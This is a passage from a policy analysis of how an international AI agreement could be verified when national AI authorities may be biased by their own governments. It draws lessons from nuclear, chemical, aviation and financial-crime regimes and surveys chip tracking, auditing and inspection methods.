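ABACC would also be hard to copy between the United States and China. Argentina and Brazil had largely ended their rivalry before the inspections began, and their presidents had toured each other's sensitive nuclear sites in the late 1980s. American officials would probably suspect a Chinese inspector at OpenAI of spying, and the suspicion might be correct. Engineers from countries with no frontier lab would be easier to accept, although fewer of them would know what to look for.

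### The Chemical Weapons Convention's low expectations

Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires every member state to have a national authority but places few conditions on it. The authority is the state's contact point for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) and other governments, and it can belong to any ministry. China's is part of the industry ministry. In the United States, the State Department is the national authority, and the Commerce Department, which also houses CAISI, collects companies' declarations.

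The convention instead requires the OPCW's inspectors to be impartial and forbids them to take instructions from any government. They choose many of the industrial sites they inspect partly at random, and they can take samples. They give 48 hours' notice before inspecting plants that make some of the riskier commercial chemicals. National officials escort the inspectors but do not write their report. A state can reject individual inspectors when the OPCW proposes them, but not after learning which plant they plan to visit.

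Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection anywhere on the other's territory. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, so a suspected state can't block it with just a few allies on the council. No state had requested a challenge inspection by 2025, perhaps because governments feared retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing.

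Governments can also use domestic law to limit the powers a treaty gives inspectors. The 1998 American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. A similar law for an AI agreement would let a government that sponsors labs decide which ones inspectors could enter.

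Syria's national authority gave inspectors a false account, and for a decade they knew it was incomplete but could not establish the truth. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which the OPCW helped to destroy. The OPCW soon found gaps in the declaration and set up a team to question Syrian officials and analyse samples. By the time President Assad fell in December 2024, the team had raised 26 issues and resolved only seven. The OPCW then said that Assad's government might have left more than 100 relevant sites undeclared.

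### The Convention on Nuclear Safety's rule on separation

The Convention on Nuclear Safety contains the clearest treaty rule against dual roles. Article 8(2) requires governments to ensure an "effective separation" between the functions of the regulator and those of any organization that promotes or uses nuclear energy. The convention came into force in 1996, and Japan was a party to it throughout NISA's existence.

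Article 8(2) of the Convention on Nuclear Safety failed in Japan partly because of its wording. It requires an "effective separation" between the functions of regulating and promoting nuclear energy, but it doesn't require separate ministries. The government could therefore put the regulator, NISA, inside METI, the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and say that the two had different jobs. The meaning of "effective" is also open to dispute. A stricter rule might forbid the same minister to oversee both the regulator and the promoter.

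The convention also has no inspectors. Governments question each other's reports at a review meeting every three years, but they have regulators of their own to defend, and a country that gives a poor answer faces no penalty. A biased authority can do less harm under the Chemical Weapons Convention because international inspectors visit chemical plants.

Article 8(2) was useful because it gave critics of NISA a standard that Japan had already accepted. Reformers in another country could use such a rule after a scandal. But an AI verifier with only this rule would rely on a government to report that its own authority lacked independence.

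### How aviation audits regulators

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited national aviation regulators since 1999. Its auditors check whether a country has adequate laws, enough qualified staff and a working system for licensing and supervising airlines. ICAO publishes the scores and warns other governments if it finds a serious danger that the country has not fixed.

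In 2015 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) issued a safety warning about Thailand after an audit found that the country's aviation department had failed to check airlines properly before licensing them. Japan and South Korea had already blocked new flights by Thai airlines after hearing of the audit's findings. The department also ran dozens of regional airports, so it was both a regulator and an operator. That October the Thai government created a separate regulator and left the airports to another department. ICAO withdrew the warning in 2017.

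The audit succeeded because Thailand needed access to other countries' airports. Other governments could act on evidence that its regulator was weak, without proof that any particular Thai aircraft was unsafe.

An audit of this kind can still fail to detect that a well-resourced regulator depends on a company. The US FAA generally did well by ICAO's measures, even though it relied on Boeing for much of what it knew about the 737 MAX. To find this dependence, auditors would have had to follow a difficult decision from beginning to end.

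Aviation also has a separate rule for accidents. Since 2016, ICAO's standards have required countries to have an investigation authority that is independent of the aviation regulator, because the regulator's own mistakes may have contributed to a crash. The countries where the aircraft was designed and built can take part in the investigation and comment on the final report.

The investigation of the 2019 Ethiopian Airlines crash shows how useful those comments can be. Both governments involved had a motive to shift blame, since Ethiopia's owned the airline and the United States had an interest in defending Boeing. Ethiopian investigators attributed the faulty sensor reading to an electrical problem that dated from the aircraft's production. American investigators thought that a bird had probably hit the sensor, and that the Ethiopian report said too little about the pilots' actions. Ethiopia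 left the Americans' final comments out of its report, so the Americans published them separately, and readers could compare the evidence from both sides. A national AI authority would find it harder to leave out an awkward fact if it had to attach a lab's or another state's objections to its report.

### The financial crime test

The rules against money laundering contain the most practical definition of independence. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets these rules, requires each country to have a financial intelligence unit. Banks send the unit reports of suspicious transactions, and it passes useful information to the police and to foreign counterparts. The unit has much in common with a national AI authority, since both receive sensitive reports from companies and sometimes have to send unwelcome news abroad.

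FATF allows a country's financial intelligence unit to be part of a ministry or another agency, but it must be "operationally independent and autonomous". The unit must be able to decide for itself what to analyse, request and pass on, and must control enough of its own resources to do so without political or industry interference. To pass the same test, the head of an AI authority would have to be able to send a finding to the verifier without a minister's permission. CAISI could not plausibly pass this test after the White House told it to stop publishing its assessments.

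FATF's evaluators grade a country's laws separately from how well its system works in practice, so a country can score well on its laws and poorly on its results. This is a better way to judge an authority than reading its founding law, although the evaluators still depend on what local officials show them.

In July 2017 the Egmont Group, through which national financial intelligence units exchange information, suspended Nigeria over its unit's lack of autonomy and handling of confidential information. The unit was part of the Economic and Financial Crimes Commission, a powerful anti-corruption agency. Losing access to the exchange threatened Nigeria's standing with foreign banks. Nigeria passed a law in 2018 that made the unit autonomous, and the group readmitted it that September.

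FATF can put countries with serious failings on its "grey list", which makes foreign banks more cautious. IMF economists estimated in 2021 that a listing reduced the money flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of GDP. But the threat is weaker against the largest economies. FATF's 2016 evaluation gave the United States its lowest grade for failing to reveal who really owned American companies, yet FATF did not put the country on the list. FATF decides by consensus, and its members include the United States and China.

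### Certifying national AI regulators

The International AI Organisation that Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) combines several of these ideas. Once it had reviewed countries' AI rules and regulators, its members would ban imports of goods that used AI from uncertified countries anywhere in their supply chains. They could also refuse to sell such countries specialised chips. (Two of Trager's co-authors worked for Microsoft, which would have to live under such rules.)

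The proposal has three advantages. The certifier would not need to handle every lab's secrets, and governments would keep control of their own companies. Even a finance minister with no interest in AI safety would have a reason to pay for a competent regulator. Thailand and Nigeria are evidence that such pressure can produce a more independent regulator within a year or two.

However, the certificate would quickly go out of date. If a certifier had approved CAISSI in early 2026 and its next review was three years away, the centre could spend most of that time under White House control with a valid certificate. The certifier would have to treat a director's dismissal or an order to stop publishing as grounds for an immediate review.

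Enforcement would be hardest against the United States and China, the countries that matter most, because many others would struggle to do without American software or Chinese electronics. Thailand, by contrast, depended on access to foreign airports. If the United States failed its review, importers would have to either ignore the result or cut themselves off from most frontier models. If the certifier needed consensus, as FATF does, either country could probably delay the decision for years.

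Trager's scheme also excludes military AI, which makes agreement more likely but lets a government reclassify a suspicious training run as military. Certification shows only that a regulator seems capable of finding violations, so the verifier would still need evidence from the labs or data centres to learn whether a particular report of no violations was true.

The table compares what each regime asks of national authorities with what it can do if they mislead it.

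| Regime | Independence it requires of the national authority | Who checks the facts | What a state risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA safeguards | None from a sponsor; more inspections are possible if operators control the state's accounts | IAEA inspectors, with their own measurements | A report to the UN Security Council |
| IAEA advisory missions | Legal and administrative separation from promoters | A visiting team, at the government's invitation | A critical report that it can keep private |
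| Euratom | None; its own inspectors do not answer to any one government | European Commission and IAEA inspectors | Sanctions on the company |
| ABACC | None; each country's inspectors examine the other's plants | Argentine, Brazilian and IAEA inspectors | A dispute with its neighbour, and a report to the Security Council |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | None | OPCW inspectors | Loss of rights in the OPCW, and referral to the UN |
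| Convention on Nuclear Safety | Effective separation of regulation from promotion | Other governments, from the state's own report | Criticism at a review meeting |
| ICAO audits and accident rules | Accident investigators must be independent of the regulator | ICAO auditors; investigators from several countries after a crash | Restrictions on its airlines |
| FATF | Freedom to analyse, request and pass on information | Evaluators from other governments | The grey list, and more cautious foreign banks |
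| Trager's proposed organisation | Whatever its standards specify | The certifier reviews the regulator, which checks the labs | Loss of export markets and possibly of chips |

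## Which safeguards could make an authority independent of its own government?

The nuclear and chemical treaties leave governments largely free to design their national authorities, so domestic law would have to provide most of an AI authority's protection from its own government. Political scientists have measured the effects of such laws for two decades and found that they help, but that governments often find ways around them.

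### What legal independence achieves

Fabrizio Gilardi built the standard index of formal independence in the early 2000s. Based on the text of the law, it scores an agency from 0 to 1 on the status of its head and board, its relations with government and parliament, its finances and organisation, and its powers. For example, an agency gets 0.67 on one item if ministers can dismiss its head only for reasons unrelated to policy, and 0 if they can dismiss the head at will.

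Because the index averages many such items, a decisive one can have little effect on the score. If an agency's leaders lost all protection from dismissal, its score would fall by less than 0.05, even though every one of them would now have to worry about displeasing the minister. A verifier that graded authorities this way would give the agency almost the same grade as before.

Martino Maggetti compared the law with practice at 16 West European agencies in *De facto independence after delegation* (2007). He found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. An agency's age, the number of political actors able to block a policy change, and membership of European networks of regulators also mattered. *Shall the law set them free?* (2013), by Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop, used a larger sample and found that agencies with stronger legal protection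 tended to be more independent of politicians. The two results are compatible, since a law can help on average and still fail in a particular country.

Governments also adapt to a regulator's formal independence through appointments, because a minister who can't give a regulator orders has more reason to choose someone who will do what the minister wants without being told. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik studied more than 700 senior appointments at West European regulators and reported in 2015 that people with ties to a governing party were more likely to get the job when the agency was formally more independent.

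*Creating a Culture of Independence* (2017), by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, gives guidance on a regulator's role, transparency, finances, leadership and staff behaviour. It warns that pressure on regulators concentrates at predictable moments, such as appointments and budget rounds. An earlier OECD report, *The Governance of Regulators* (2014), recommends considering an independent regulator where the same rules apply to government and private bodies. A government that owned part of one lab but not its competitors would create much the same situation.

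### A separate law and a protected head

A statute that puts the authority outside the sponsoring ministry ends that ministry's control over the authority's staff and reports. But the reforms in Japan and the United States did not stop heads of government from pressuring the regulators.

A fixed term with protection from dismissal is meant to block that pressure. Governments can evade it by leaving the post to an acting head, declining to renew a term, or abolishing the office. In 2012, Hungary replaced its data protection commissioner's office with a new authority and ended the commissioner's six-year term early. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that this broke EU law, but the commissioner did not return to the job. An international agreement could include a similar rule, though the Hungarian case suggests it would be more effective at exposing a dismissal than reversing it.

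In the United States, Congress can no longer protect most regulators from dismissal without cause. In March 2025, President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), citing his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". On 29 June 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this restriction was unconstitutional.

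Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, who must be able to remove the people who use it on his behalf. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, all of which the Court considers executive. The majority overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision Congress had relied on to create independent commissions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions at will. On the same day, the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal because of the bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI authority could not claim.

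An American authority that licensed training runs or fined labs would clearly exercise executive power. Congress could still write a five-year term into the law, but the president could end it at any time.

The ruling may leave room for an independent body that only finds facts. The Supreme Court noted that some offices have no executive power, and it cited an older case that distinguished powers "of an investigative and informative nature" from the power to sue. Congress could try to assign the collection and reporting of information to a protected body and leave penalties to a department. It already has a similar body, the Government Accountability Office, whose head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president.

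That design would be risky in two ways. A body without enforcement powers might need a department's help to get documents from a reluctant lab. A court could also decide that reporting to a foreign organisation is diplomacy, which belongs largely to the president. Writing the protection into the agreement would not rule out such a decision, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that a treaty can't override the Constitution.

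The Congressional Research Service lists other tools that Congress can use, such as Senate approval of nominees, general procedural rules, a minimum number of members for any decision, and supermajority votes. These would need careful design for an authority that fails when it doesn't issue findings. The National Labor Relations Board, which judges disputes between workers and employers, couldn't decide cases for most of 2025 because Trump's dismissal of a member had left it with too few. An AI authority with the same rule could be stopped from issuing findings in the same way. It would be better to require a supermajority to withhold a finding, and to send any finding that the members failed to vote on.

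### Money and staff

If the government does not control the authority's budget, it cannot cut inspections after an awkward report. The usual methods are a levy on the industry, a budget set for several years, or a budget request that goes straight to parliament. A levy set by law, which the labs must pay whatever the authority finds, would keep the authority from depending on the companies instead of a minister.

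Even an unusually well-protected budget can do little for an authority's independence if the government can replace the person who requests the money, as the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau shows. The bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of annual votes in Congress, an arrangement the Supreme Court upheld in 2024. In February 2025 its acting head, whom Trump had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter. Congress then cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

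Hiring limits address officials' loyalty to past and future employers. The evidence on how future jobs affect officials is mixed. Patent examiners in the United States granted more patents to firms that later hired them, according to a 2018 study by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann. But a 2015 study by Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US financial markets regulator who later joined law firms defending companies had generally pursued cases more aggressively, apparently to demonstrate their skills. An engineer at an AI authority could impress a future employer either by finding a hidden training run or by being easy to deal with.

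A cooling-off period, during which former officials may not work for a lab, makes the second strategy less rewarding. Two years away from frontier research could also make an official's knowledge obsolete, so the authority should probably pay her for part of that period. Governments usually forget to restrict moves between the regulator and the sponsoring ministry. Japan banned nuclear regulators from returning to promotional ministries, but officials from those ministries still took the top posts at the regulator. An AI authority would need limits on arrivals as well as departures, and they should cover staff on loan from the sponsoring ministry.

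### Disclosure, recusal and state shares

Disclosure tells outsiders about an official's interests, and recusal takes the official off cases that affect them. Disclosure alone can backfire. In an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, published in 2005, advisers helped people estimate the value of coins in a jar, and some earned more if the estimate was too high. Those who had to disclose this incentive gave more inflated advice than those who did not, and their listeners failed to discount it enough. For a verifier, a disclosed conflict should therefore lead to more checking as well as being recorded.

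Recusal rules often allow waivers. The White House gave its AI adviser David Sacks waivers in 2025 that let him work on policy despite his financial interests in technology. The main American conflict-of-interest statute also exempts the president. More fundamentally, a government that owns a lab can't step aside from decisions about it the way a single official can.

A government can try to solve that problem with a firewall, which puts its shares in the hands of a separate body with no part in regulation. The OECD's guidelines on state-owned companies recommend such a separation. Britain used a version of this after the 2008 financial crisis, when the Treasury set up a company to manage its shares in rescued banks at arm's length. In 2013 a parliamentary commission on banking dismissed the company as a fig leaf for direct government control. Ministers had found it hard to stay out of decisions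 about a bank that taxpayers owned.

A firewall can keep the people who manage the government's shares in a lab from contacting the regulator, and requiring both sides to log their contacts would make breaches easier to prove. But the finance minister would still know that finding a violation would cost the government billions, and so would have an incentive to protect the lab. Selling the shares would remove that incentive, and promising in advance to give any gains to a fund the government can't spend would weaken it.

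### A duty to report

The safeguards described so far protect people who might report honestly. A legal duty to send findings directly to the verifier also removes some opportunities to interfere. In the hypothetical chain from lab to authority to ministry, the verifier heard of an unwelcome fact about 23% of the time when the authority and the ministry each passed it on half the time. Without the ministry's review, the figure would be 45% (0.9 × 0.5). If other protections also led the authority to pass the fact on 90% of the time, the figure would be 81%.

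US law requires the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, to send its budget requests and recommendations to Congress at the same time as to the president, and bars other agencies from requiring prior approval. Similar wording could let an AI authority report to a verifier at the same time as to its own government, without another agency's prior approval.

Greece shows what can happen to an official who reports honestly to an international body. Its governments had sent false deficit figures to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. In 2010 Andreas Georgiou, a former IMF economist, took over a new national statistics agency. He put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP, and Eurostat accepted the figure. Greek prosecutors pursued him for years. He was accused of inflating the deficit but never convicted of it, though a court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for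 sending the figures without his board's approval.

Georgiou had Eurostat's public support and still spent years in court. A law that creates a duty to report therefore has to name the person who decides and protect that person from prosecution for the decision. Since 2015, EU law has made the heads of national statistics offices solely responsible for the content and timing of their releases.

A publication calendar strengthens a general duty to publish because everyone can see when a date is missed. On 1 August 2025, Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. The bureau still released the next month's figures on schedule. By contrast, CAISI had no publication calendar when officials told it to stop publishing, so there was no missed date for the public to notice.

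Governments can still meet a reporting requirement while disclosing little. An authority might publish its report on time but leave out the table of unresolved cases, so the law should specify what reports must contain, including the numbers of inspections, open investigations and withheld findings.

### Protecting informants

An informant can overcome nearly every other form of suppression because she needs neither a budget nor a minister's permission. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied large American frauds in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010) and found that employees exposed 41% of those in health care, against 14% elsewhere. The gap exists partly because people who expose fraud against the government can claim a share of the money recovered. Among informants whose names became public, 82% lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed.

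An AI agreement would need to protect people who report dangers, both at the labs and at the authority. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, protects lab employees who work on serious risks if they report a danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people within the company, but it doesn't list an international verifier. An official at the authority who sent classified evidence abroad could go to prison, even if the evidence was accurate.

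Official channels can also send a complaint through the person with the most reason to block it. In 2019 an American intelligence officer filed a complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine, and the intelligence agencies' inspector general judged it urgent. The acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks on the Justice Department's advice. The Director of National Intelligence now chairs the Super Intelligence Force. A safer channel would let an official with security clearance complain directly to a small, cleared team at the verifier, and would require the government to prove that any later dismissal was for a reason other than the complaint.

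### Can outside auditors fill the gap?

Auditors outside government can't lose their jobs in a ministerial reshuffle, but they may depend on the labs instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) points out that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests run by the companies themselves or by vendors they choose. It proposes a clearinghouse to accredit and fund evaluators.

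A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat offers strong evidence for changing who chooses and pays auditors. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the real levels were higher. Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central pool and had others repeat some of their measurements. They reported in 2013 that these auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that broke the limit, and that the factories then cut their pollution.

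The experiment worked with a state regulator that owned none of the factories. A government that owned part of a lab could fill the pool with lenient auditors or withdraw a strict one's licence. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends that public bodies do the most sensitive AI audits themselves and let private firms handle more routine ones under public oversight. It bases this on nine auditing regimes, mostly in American industries such as aviation and finance, in which public bodies were more involved when the risks were greater and the information was more sensitive. But the paper does not measure which regimes worked best, and it counts public bodies among the most independent auditors, which is reasonable only when the government does not own the company being audited.

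The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, so a company that disliked its auditor's findings could withdraw without breaking the law. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, welcomed the accord but warned that one company abandoning its voluntary commitments could endanger the public.

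On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the labs, a limit on using new models to build their successors, and a slower pace of progress overall. The testing proposal, quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), calls for "rigorous, mandatory testing by government agencies and/or third-party organizations they license". The government could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company, but it would have to follow a defined administrative process, which Amodei wants in order to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

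Such a process would help a verifier by creating a record to compare with the government's report. Anthropic also has a reason to want one after June's export controls, which officials lifted through informal negotiations. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) cites legal scholars who consider this style of control less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation, and recommends that Congress create a new expert agency.

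Amodei's scheme would still depend on whoever controlled the testers. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, notes that he names CAISSI as an agency that could set safety thresholds and block models. CAISSI would then have real power over the labs but, after *Slaughter*, no reliable protection from the president. The politicians overseeing it would have more reason to interfere, since its findings could stop a product. In June, Amodei had used the Federal Aviation Administration as his model, even though it relies on Boeing.

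Hot Air also objects that the available auditors come from the same circle of funders and friends as Anthropic. It offers more insults than evidence that any audit was biased, but few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them have worked with the labs. A register of auditors' clients, funders and former employers would let others judge each case.

Limited access is another weakness. Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators access much like an employee's. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the promise but writes that neither company has fully kept it, because both also want to protect intellectual property. He doubts that mandatory risk reports would stop a company determined to game them.

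Another proposal, from Google DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis, would copy FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the proposal. A body that the labs paid for and helped run would be harder for a president to command, but its structure would favor the industry's interests.

State governments could be a better counterweight because a president can't dismiss their officials. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report serious incidents to a state agency and disclose how much outsiders were involved in assessing their models, but it does not require an audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) covers state bills on outside assessment, along with federal and industry plans. A verifier could compare a state's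 report on a lab with the federal government's.

Federal law could remove that source by overriding state law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's plan for federal rules described this override in far more detail than it described the institutions that would assess models, and that most of those institutions do not exist yet. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

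### Expertise, accountability and secrets

Each of these safeguards has drawbacks. Strict hiring rules, for example, could leave the authority independent but easy to fool. Stein and colleagues estimate very roughly that a large jurisdiction could need hundreds of public employees for AI audits. Banning everyone with lab experience would be a mistake, because a violation the authority misses misleads a verifier as much as one it hides. A government could pay engineers near-market salaries, bar them from working on a former employer's files for a few years, and have a second team repeat a sample of their analyses.

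The objection about accountability is more serious. In *Slaughter*, the majority argued that officials whom the president can't remove escape voters' control. Citizens who elect a government to win the AI race might reasonably resent an unelected engineer who could slow the effort down.

An official can state what happened without deciding what to do about it. If a lab trained an undeclared model, the authority could report this, and elected politicians could still choose the penalty, defend the lab or even leave the agreement. Voters can hold them responsible for that choice only if they know what the lab did. The argument for independence is much weaker for setting the threshold above which a training run must be declared, because how much risk to accept is a political choice.

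Officials also have good reasons to keep some findings secret. A report on a stolen model might help the thieves, and a declaration of a military training run could reveal what the armed forces are planning. But a blanket exemption for national security would cover the cases in which a government most wants to mislead its rivals. The law could instead allow short delays and redactions. The authority would have to tell the verifier each time it withheld something, under which rule and until when, so the verifier could count how often this happened. An official outside the sponsoring ministry, preferably a judge, would have to approve any extension.

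### What an outsider could observe

A foreign government or verifier can rely on a safeguard only if it would notice when the safeguard failed. The table ranks the safeguards by how easy their failure is to observe, starting with the easiest.

| Rank | Safeguard | What an outsider can see | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reports on fixed dates with required contents | A late, missing or shortened report | Findings the authority never recorded |
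| 2 | Fixed term and protection from dismissal | An early departure or a long-vacant post | Threats, and the loyalty of the person appointed |
| 3 | Separate statute and ministry | The law, and any change to it | Private instructions |
| 4 | Protected funding | The budget and the number of staff | Money and inspectors moved away from one lab |
| 5 | Outside auditors | Who appoints and pays them, and any published findings | Limits on what the lab shows them |
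| 6 | Hiring limits and cooling-off periods | The careers of senior staff | Promises of future jobs |
| 7 | Firewall around state shares | The size of the stake and who manages it | Conversations between shareholder and regulator |
| 8 | Disclosure and recusal | Declared interests and published waivers | Undeclared interests and informal advice |
| 9 | Protection for informants | The law, and cases that reach court | People who stayed silent |

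The order is a judgement, and it would differ in a country that does not publish budgets or explain why officials leave. It is also not a ranking by importance. Informants come last because nobody can count the warnings that people were too afraid to give, yet a single informant could reveal a training run that the authority had left out of years of punctual reports. A government that wanted its authority to look independent with little effort would start with the statute, which foreigners can easily read. Letting its officials speak directly to the verifier would be a harder commitment to make, but more convincing.

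## What can an international verifier check without trusting the authority?

A determined government can work around almost any safeguard in its own law, so the verifier needs some evidence not chosen by the national authority. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call gathering such evidence direct verification, as opposed to indirect verification through a domestic regulator. They expect verifiers to prefer direct checks, which give more reliable information, and inspected states to prefer indirect ones, which protect their secrets.

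Most direct checks still need permission from the host government, which controls the visas, the premises and the power supply. But a verifier knows at once when a government turns its inspectors away, whereas it can't tell when an authority has left a finding out of its report.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into four questions. Did the lab train and run its models as it declared? Do those models comply with the rules? Did the known data centres run any large undeclared computing jobs? Does the country have other large data centres, or scattered collections of chips, that nobody declared? A lab that wants to cheat will do so where the verifier's checks are weakest, so perfect records from known data centres give little assurance if there may be a secret one.

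### Finding the chips

A verifier could start counting chips at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. They think a verifier could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a registered data centre. For imported chips, the verifier would depend mostly on the exporting countries, so the importer's authority would have little chance to alter the count. China makes some AI chips itself, and the verifier would need China's permission to visit those factories.

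Chips already in use are harder to count. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They estimate that better tracing would still leave around a million chips unaccounted for. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't establish where it is, and Epoch had matched only 15% of the chips to the facilities that house them.

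A verifier can search for data centres by satellite without anyone's permission, mainly by looking for cooling equipment. In one test, an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. Drones capture more detail but need access to the country's airspace, and getting electricity records requires cooperation from utilities, which the host government can influence. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that nobody can fully rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

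The usefulness of satellites depends on the agreement's compute threshold. If each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, 10,000 of them need about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues, sets a ceiling of 10^24, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. The same chips could reach that in about three days. Satellites would therefore be much more useful for enforcing the higher limit, although a developer could still split one training run across several small sites.

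### Checking the records of training

For known data centres, Harack and colleagues describe a way to check a lab's work without showing the verifier the model:

1. Equipment that both sides have examined records what the lab's chips do. For each part of the record it publishes a short code, a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the contents without revealing them.
2. The verifier asks to check some of those parts.
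3. The lab sends them, encrypted, to a data centre that both sides guard, preferably in a neutral country.
4. A program there confirms that the data match the codes and tests whether the work obeyed the rules.
5. Both sides receive the results, and the data centre erases the lab's data.

The national authority has no part in this arrangement. The verifier needs the host government's permission to install the equipment, and the government could later unplug it, but the verifier would notice the missing codes. The arrangement would lose most of its value if the authority serviced the equipment for the verifier or chose which records to check.

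A verifier also has to know that the records cover all the work the chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that a data centre show that its unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. For example, 50,000 chips provide 36 million chip-hours in 30 days (50,000 × 720). If verified jobs account for 33 million, the other 3 million are enough for about 4 × 10^24 operations. That is 4% of a 10^26 threshold, but four times the draft treaty's ceiling.

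Little of this equipment is ready. Baker and colleagues estimate that precise checks might need a sensor or network monitor for every chip, which would mean millions of devices. They also expect existing chip security features to be hackable. Harack and colleagues think states could verify rules on data-centre computing within a few years if they made a serious effort, but they acknowledge that there is no publicly known robust solution to some of the security problems a neutral data centre faces.

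### Inspectors, insiders and spies

Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. Inspectors could already count chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Both work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt frontier development, so they have a reason to hope verification is feasible. But their basic point is sound, since counting equipment requires no new technology.

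Inspectors can't examine millions of chips every month, so Harack and colleagues would have them confirm what a data centre contains at the start, recheck equipment after repairs or when the verifier has suspicions, and make random visits. The host government could still undermine a visit by delaying visas or warning the lab, so the agreement would need to set short deadlines for entry.

Insiders can reveal what equipment misses, because many people work on a frontier model. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They suggest that verifiers regularly meet lab employees in person, which would make it harder for an employer or government to silence those employees. Harack and colleagues are less hopeful when the stakes are high, because a government could keep witnesses away from interviewers or staff a secret project with loyal people.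 Interviews therefore depend heavily on the host government's cooperation, even if the authority's officials stay out of the room. Automation could also mean that fewer people know about a project.

A verifier would have to rely on people even more to check limits on research, because research can need far fewer chips than a frontier training run. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), another MIRI paper, suggests tracking the relatively few researchers who can advance the frontier and interviewing them regularly.

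Other countries' intelligence services can gather evidence without the host government's cooperation. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA often learned of violations from national agencies, and the draft treaty would have its verification body rely on member states for key intelligence. But a rival government also has an interest in what the verifier concludes. In March 2003, shortly before the United States invaded Iraq, the IAEA told the UN Security Council that US-supplied documents about an Iraqi attempt to buy uranium from Niger were not authentic. An AI verifier would likewise need its own analysts to check what governments gave it.

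| Check | What the host government must allow | How the authority could still interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Factory records of chips | Nothing, if the chips are imported | By misreporting where chips went after arrival |
| Satellite images | Nothing | By giving a false explanation of a suspicious building |
| Electricity records | Access to utilities' data | By selecting the records |
| Equipment in data centres | Installation and repairs | By servicing the equipment or choosing the samples |
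| Inspections | Visas and prompt entry | By warning the lab |
| Interviews and informants | Private contact with staff | By choosing interviewees or exposing informants |
| Foreign intelligence | Nothing | By disputing the evidence |

### Grading the authority

A verifier would not have the resources to repeat every check, so it would have to decide how far to rely on each authority. The IAEA's basic safeguards template already lets inspectors inspect more closely where a plant's operators control the state's nuclear material accounts. An AI verifier could go further and estimate what share of violations an authority reports.

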